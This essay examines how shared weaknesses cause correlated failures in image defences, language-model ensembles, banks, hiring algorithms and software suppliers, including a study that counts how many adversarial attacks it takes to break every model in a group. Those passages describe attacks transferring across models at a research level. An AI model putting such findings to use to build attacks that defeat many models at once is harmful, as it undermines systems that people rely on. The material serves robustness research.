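Wang and colleagues found that attacks transferred much more between defences that clean an image before it reaches the classifier. They tested eight, which used blurring, compression or an image-generating model to remove alterations. Images altered to get past one defence also got past the others 80% of the time on average. All eight defences used the same classifier, so the result concerns only the cleaning step. But it weakens the case for switching between such defences at random to be less predictable to attackers.

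### Why an ensemble can share the weakness

As with ordinary mistakes, a majority vote protects against altered inputs only if those inputs rarely fool most of the models at once. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if the models are diverse enough and each is unlikely enough to be fooled, the vote's failure rate falls exponentially as models are added. But *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) points out that advanced attacks can fool several models in existing ensembles at once.

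An attacker also chooses which inputs a system receives. In Eckhardt and Lee's model of software, the chance that two programs fail together is an average over all the inputs they might receive. If two programs fail together on only one input in a million, using both gives excellent protection against accidents but none against an attacker who finds that input and sends it every time. Tests on random inputs are therefore a poor measure of resistance to attack, and a developer has to search for inputs that make the programs fail together.

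In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) use that search to estimate how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. If one attack breaks every model in a group of eight, the group is a monoculture in this sense. If it takes eight attacks, no two models share a weakness that the search could find. They measured two groups of language models before and after training them on the outputs of the same stronger models, a common way to improve a model cheaply.

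| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five from one family | 3.3 attacks | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 attacks | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Some of the fall may have occurred because the extra training made each model easier to break, regardless of the teacher. In a third group, which had ten small models, individual resistance fell by 5% while the group measure fell by 15%. A simpler experiment with models that read handwritten digits isolates the shared weakness better. There, a common teacher reduced the number of attacks needed without noticeably changing how easy each model was to fool, so testing the models one by one would not have revealed the change.

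Every stage of a process can share the same weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if similar AI models write, defend and test a program, the tester is likely to overlook what the writer overlooked.

### When one way in is enough

Variety makes a system less safe if an attacker has to defeat only one part, just as it made the dyke more likely to flood. For example, if any one of five different models can approve a payment, an attacker can try each until one makes a mistake.

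Computer networks often have the same weakness. Birman and Schneider describe groups of computers that trust one another more than they trust outsiders. An attacker who takes over any member can use that trust to reach the rest. A mixed group gives the attacker more flaws to try, because each kind of computer has its own, and the attacker needs only one that works.

They suggest reducing the trust between computers. If each computer can reach only the files and machines it needs, a break-in exposes only a small part of the network. Using different systems then limits how far one flaw can spread, instead of adding more ways for an attacker to compromise the whole network. A manager should therefore restrict access before adding different systems.

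### Mixing, rotating or hardening

Rotation varies the target over time. A pest of one crop declines under rotation if

growth in a year with the crop × share that survives the years without it < 1

If a pest multiplies tenfold in a year of potatoes and loses 95% of its numbers in a year without them, planting potatoes every other year halves its population every two years. If it lost only 10% a year, the farmer would have to wait 22 years between potato crops to keep it from increasing, which is why rotation does little against a fungus as durable as TR4. Enemies can also adapt to a regular rotation. Many American farmers controlled the western corn rootworm by alternating maize with soybeans, until some beetles began laying their eggs in soybean fields, which had been planted with maize by the time the eggs hatched the next spring.

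| Defence | Better when | Weak when |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | The enemy spreads between neighbours, few strains or attacks work on several varieties, and the system can lose some parts | One breach exposes everything, or the varieties share a weakness |
| Rotation | The enemy dies quickly without its target and can't easily move elsewhere | It can wait, or predict the next target |
| Uniform hardening | Every part must hold, mistakes in setting up are the main danger, and repairs outrun attacks | A new flaw spreads before anyone can repair it |

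Hardening also makes every machine depend on whoever supplies the repairs, so a faulty update can disable them all at once. All three defences need maintenance. A farmer has to watch for strains that attack a second variety and replace that variety before those strains become common, and a security team has to repeat its tests whenever the models or the attacks change.

One organisation may need more than one of these defences. If all of a company's laptops can open the same customer database, a thief needs only one of them, so the company should keep them identical, carefully configured and quickly repaired. It should keep its backups on a different system with separate passwords, because it can recover from an attack as long as one backup survives.

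## Keep a whole market from failing at once

A company can keep its backups on a different system, but it can't decide what its competitors use. Buying the best-rated security software is a sensible choice for each hospital, but if every hospital in a city does it, they all end up with the same product. One faulty update can then close every emergency department on the same morning, leaving patients with nowhere else to go.

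### Two banks and two assets

Suppose two banks can lend to farmers or to shipping companies. Each year, each kind of loan has a 9% chance of a mild shock and a 1% chance of a severe one, independently of the other kind. A bank with all its money in one kind of loan fails if that kind suffers any shock. A bank that splits its money equally between the two fails if either kind suffers a severe shock or both suffer mild ones in the same year.

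If each bank specialises in a different kind of loan, then

each bank fails: 0.09 + 0.01 = 10%

both fail: 0.1² = 1%

If both banks split their money equally, they hold the same portfolio and always fail together:

both fail: (1 − 0.99²) + 0.09² = 0.0199 + 0.0081 = 2.8%

Splitting the money cuts each bank's risk by 72%, so both banks have good reason to do it. But it nearly triples the chance that both fail in the same year.

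Splitting the banks' money is better for the public unless a double failure does more than ten times as much harm as a single one. In a century, specialised banks would have about 18 years with a single failure and one year with a double failure, while banks that split their money would have no single failures and 2.8 double ones. A double failure could be more than ten times as harmful because a surviving bank can buy a failed bank's loans and take over its customers. If both fail, nobody is left to do so, and sound businesses may lose their credit too.

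*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) finds the same trade-off in a formal model. If systemic crises bring extra costs, full diversification is no longer best, and the best amount can be arbitrarily low. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) describes the conflict between the assets each bank wants to hold and the distribution of assets that best protects the system. According to *A plan for better banking* (Harvard Gazette, 2011), regulation that makes individual banks safer may therefore make the whole system more dangerous.

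Also in 2011, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Robert May, whose work on food-web stability came up earlier, compared banks to ecosystems in *Nature*. They argued that when all banks do the same thing, each may minimise its own risk, but the risk of the whole system collapsing is at its highest.

Specialisation is still risky. A 2004 study for the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, attributed nine of 13 major banking crises in the twentieth century to concentrated lending. If every bank lends mainly to property developers, the banks are both specialised and alike.

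Banks can also choose a mix between the two extremes. Suppose a mild shock destroys 30% of the value of the loans it hits, a severe one destroys 80%, and a bank fails once it has lost a quarter of its money. These figures fit the example above and can also be applied to a bank that puts three-quarters of its money into one kind of loan.

| Portfolios | Each bank fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank entirely in a different kind of loan | 10% | 1% |
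| Both banks half and half | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Both banks three-quarters in the same kind | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Each bank three-quarters in a different kind | 1.9% | 1% |

The last arrangement is best for everyone. A bank with only a quarter of its money in shipping survives a severe shock to shipping, while a bank with half does not. The figures depend on the assumed losses, and with other losses an equal split could be safest for each bank. But in the last two rows, each bank is equally safe whichever kind of loan it favours, so a regulator who persuaded the two to favour different kinds would nearly halve the double failures without making either bank riskier.

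Banks may still prefer to be alike. In 2007 the economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer pointed out that a government can let one bank fail but may have to rescue many that fail together. A bank that expects such a rescue is better off failing with the others than failing alone.

### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

The two banks do worse together only when a shock arrives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that similar choices can do harm even without a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every user the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest applicant on its ranking who is still available.

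For example, suppose three applicants are worth £200,000, £100,000 and nothing to either firm. Each firm's recruiters rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Rankings follow the *Mallows model*, in which each pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor (0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm). The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

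| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | £124,100 | £122,900 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | £127,700 | £123,600 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then hires someone worth £123,600 on average instead of £124,100. The two firms would do best in total if only one used it.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, the second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it ranked the remaining applicants itself, it might notice a good one whom the algorithm had placed last.

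Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

1. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either is better on average than the second choice on the same ranking.
2. The firm that hires second does better if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other models of error don't. In the *Plackett–Luce model*, which fills each place in the ranking by a weighted lottery among the remaining applicants, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In one case with 15 applicants, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that the second firm did better with its rival's ranking than with an independent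 one of equal accuracy.

The loss also occurs only if the algorithm is just slightly better than the recruiters. In the example, it must rank the best applicant first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own recruiters. Above it, both firms gain from using the algorithm.

The losses in the worked examples are small: 0.5% in the table, about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, and about 0.2% in another with three firms. But Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the total value of the hires can turn from positive to negative if a bad hire can cost more than he or she produces.

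In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that firms acting in their own interest in a related model achieve at least half of the best possible total welfare. They conclude that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. But a guarantee of half still allows a large loss, and they leave open how large the loss could be in the 2021 model.

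### Applicants whom every employer rejects

A small average loss can hide a large loss to one person. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, recount the case of Kyle Behm, whom one employer after another rejected. Behm eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured how often applicants are rejected by every employer they apply to. They used records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The records came from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, at least 50 current employees play the games, and pymetrics trains a model to recognise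 applicants who play like them. It keeps an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance can affect many applications.

The models recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications on average. The last column below shows how many people would have been rejected everywhere if every position had rejected applicants independently at that rate.

| Applications per person | Rejected everywhere | Rough figure for independent decisions |
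|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% |

Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's actual rejection rate, and also found an excess for every number of applications. Part of this excess is automatic, because 42 of the models served more than one employer. But few people applied to two employers that used the same model, so most of the excess comes from different models that weighed the same game results similarly.

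To see what independent employers would do, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. But the comparison is limited because the researchers had made the fictitious applicants about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Even employers with separate methods would tend to reject the same weak candidates, just as separate teams of programmers fail on the same hard cases. The excess in the pymetrics data therefore combines the effect of a shared vendor with real differences between people, and the study can't fully separate the two.

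A simulation suggests that the rejected applicants were suitable for some jobs. When pymetrics ran 939 of its applicants through 495 models, each applicant received recommendations from at least 52. But people don't apply for every job. If they applied at random to positions like those they had already tried, they would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If decisions were independent, ten would be enough.

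Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such findings show monoculture is bad. If 100 people compete for 60 jobs, 40 will go without, whether the employers use one algorithm or twenty. A variety of algorithms can also favour people with the means to apply widely. The first point is a good reply to the claim that monoculture reduces the number of people in work. But varied algorithms may still spread rejections more evenly, which matters if one person being out of work for two years does more harm than several people being out of work for shorter periods.

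They take another objection more seriously. Employers learn little about people they never hire, so if all of them share an algorithm that avoids unusual candidates, none will discover that it is wrong about them. The designers can correct this while keeping the shared algorithm by having it recommend some candidates for whom its predictions are uncertain.

Sharing an AI model does not always make decisions more alike, although summaries of a 2022 study by Bommasani and colleagues often suggest that it does. The blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture* by elmerdata explains that in the study, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform, but sharing an underlying model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it.

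### One file and 8.5 million computers

A shared supplier can also stop many organisations from working at all. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. A product's share of all computers can therefore be a poor guide to its potential damage.

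CrowdStrike's program uses such files to recognise new kinds of attack. The company's root-cause analysis, published that August, traces the crash to a file format that allowed for 21 input values when the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. The new file required a particular value there, and the program tried to read past the end of its list. Because the program ran in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. The tool that checked files before release was also built to expect 21 values, so it let the file through.

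CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not restart to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the loss.

Some customers had deliberately kept part of their fleet on an older version of the program. This did not help because, according to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, the setting applied to the program but not to the files, which went to every version at once. Cloudflare's two proxies had the same weakness because both received an oversized file. CrowdStrike has since started releasing its files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

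But several outages in one week do not prove a shared weakness. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. If large outages were independent and averaged two a week, five or more would happen in the same week two or three times a year.

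There may still be an indirect connection. Organisations are hurrying to repair software flaws that AI has found, and rushed repairs can cause outages. The director of national intelligence gave this as the reason for the National Security Agency's outage. An investigator should look for such a shared pressure as well as a shared program.

### Separate AI products with shared foundations

Buyers of AI have even more trouble seeing what they share. *The AI Resilience Challenge* (Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, November 2026) distinguishes between two risks, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). *Concentration risk* arises when several products depend on one supplier, such as a cloud company, whose failure stops them all. *Correlation risk* arises when products keep running but make the same bad decisions, perhaps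 because their developers trained them on similar data.

A second supplier helps with outages only if the two products rely on different underlying suppliers. It may not help with correlated errors at all, since language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. These errors are also harder to notice than outages. When several AI systems agree on a mistake, the agreement looks like confirmation, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out.

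The Zurich report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It identifies ways failures could spread but does not measure how often they do or what they cost, so it is most useful as a list of things to check.

Other surveys suggest that few companies have checked them. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* describes a 2026 IBM survey of 1,000 executives. Ninety-one per cent said they did not fully understand their organisation's dependencies on AI vendors, models and infrastructure, and 71% said it would be hard to switch their main vendor or model. IBM sells services to companies with these worries, so the figures may be too high.

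*AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026) reports that AI risks are becoming harder for insurers to price. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs £1 million. It expects to pay £10 million a year, and if the failures are independent, it will almost never pay more than £20 million. Now suppose that a tenth of each customer's risk comes from a model that all 1,000 use. The expected cost is still £10 million a year, but once in a thousand years, on average, the model will fail for all of them at once and the insurer will owe £1 billion. The insurer can't tell which case it is in from a few years of ordinary claims, so it has to ask its customers which models they use.

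Financial markets add a danger, because the systems' decisions affect one another. If many funds use similar models and all sell the same shares, their sales push down the price, which may lead the models to sell more. According to elmerdata, the Bank of England warned in 2025 that reliance on a few vendors' models could lead traders to take increasingly correlated positions. In lecture slides on AI and finance, the economist Danielsson (2026) argues that people are more varied than AI and therefore more stabilising. Danielsson also warns that trust in AI grows as it performs well in normal times, although it has little experience of rare, extreme events. People may therefore rely on the models most just before the extreme events that the models handle worst.

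### Who pays for variety

A company that uses an unusual supplier bears the whole cost, but others get part of the benefit. Suppose a second payment system would cost a bank £2 million a year. It would reduce expected losses by £1.5 million for the bank and by another £1 million for its customers and other banks. The system is worth buying overall, but the bank would lose money by buying it. Companies left to choose for themselves therefore tend to diversify too little, and each of the main remedies makes a different party pay.

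| Remedy | Who pays | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | The customer, for two contracts and more training | A model, cloud or data source that both suppliers use |
| Staged updates | The supplier, for monitoring, and customers who wait longer | Faults that appear only after the last stage |
| Concentration limits | The largest supplier, and customers who wanted its product | Similar weaknesses in the smaller suppliers |
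| Reporting of dependencies | Every company that reports, and the regulator | Anything that nobody acts on |

The best way to use a second supplier depends on how many of a system's parts must work for it to function. Suppose two suppliers each serve half of a city's hospital computers, and one supplier fails. If each hospital uses only one supplier, half the hospitals close and the rest can take some of their patients. If every hospital divides its computers between the two, every hospital loses half of them. Dividing them is better if a hospital can manage with half its computers, but much worse if it can't, because then every hospital closes.

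Staged updates are probably the cheapest remedy, because they don't require different products. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% would go without protection from a new attack for an extra hour, so the delay should be short for urgent security files and can be longer for new features. Customers who update first take a risk on behalf of the others, so it is fair for the supplier to start with its own machines and with customers who have agreed to go first.

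A limit on market share reduces how far any one failure can reach. If four suppliers have 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of a market, the chance that two customers picked at random share a supplier is

0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52%

Capping the largest share at 40% and dividing the rest equally lowers this to 28%. But the cap moves customers to suppliers they had judged worse. If those suppliers fail more often, the market will have many small failures instead of a few large ones, as the two banks would if they went back to specialising. Again, whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse the large failures are.

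The calculation is also wrong if the suppliers are not really separate. If two of the small ones resell the largest one's model, 90% of customers depend on that model, and the chance that two random customers use the same model is 82%. No customer can discover this alone, because it depends on what everyone else has bought. Someone has to collect the information centrally, so reporting should come before any limit on market share. The reports need protection, because they would show an attacker which supplier to target.

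### What regulators require

Financial regulators have gone furthest with reporting. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Before a firm signs a contract for an important service, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. It must also plan how it would leave the supplier. The Act allows firms to use several suppliers but does not require it.

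Supervisors use the registers to find suppliers that much of the financial system depends on. In November 2025 they named 19 of these, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and placed them under direct oversight. Britain has had similar rules since January 2025 for any supplier that the Treasury designates as critical. British banks must also set a limit on how long each important service can be down, and since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within that limit during severe but plausible disruption.

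Rules on lending do less to limit similarity between banks. Under the Basel Committee's standards, a large bank may not normally lend any one group of connected borrowers more than 25% of its *Tier 1 capital*, which is mainly its shareholders' money. The most important global banks must hold extra capital because their failure would do the most damage. The first rule encourages each bank to spread its loans, but neither rule limits how closely one bank's portfolio may resemble another's. Stress tests partly fill this gap, since supervisors apply the same imaginary recession to all the large banks and can find that many of them would suffer from the same losses.

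In hiring, New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated screening tool. Enforcement has been weak. elmerdata cites a state audit that found at least 17 compliance problems among 32 companies, while the city had found only one in the same group. Even perfect enforcement would not reveal a monoculture, because the bias audits measure how a tool treats different groups, not how many employers use it.

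A vendor's overall figures can hide discrimination too. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones. The ratio is 0.90, and American regulators may investigate when it falls below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found that about 26% of applications from Black candidates went to positions where the ratio was below 0.8 and the disparity was significant. They recommend that auditors check every position. An auditor with those records could also follow individual applicants across employers and count how many the vendor's models rejected everywhere they applied.
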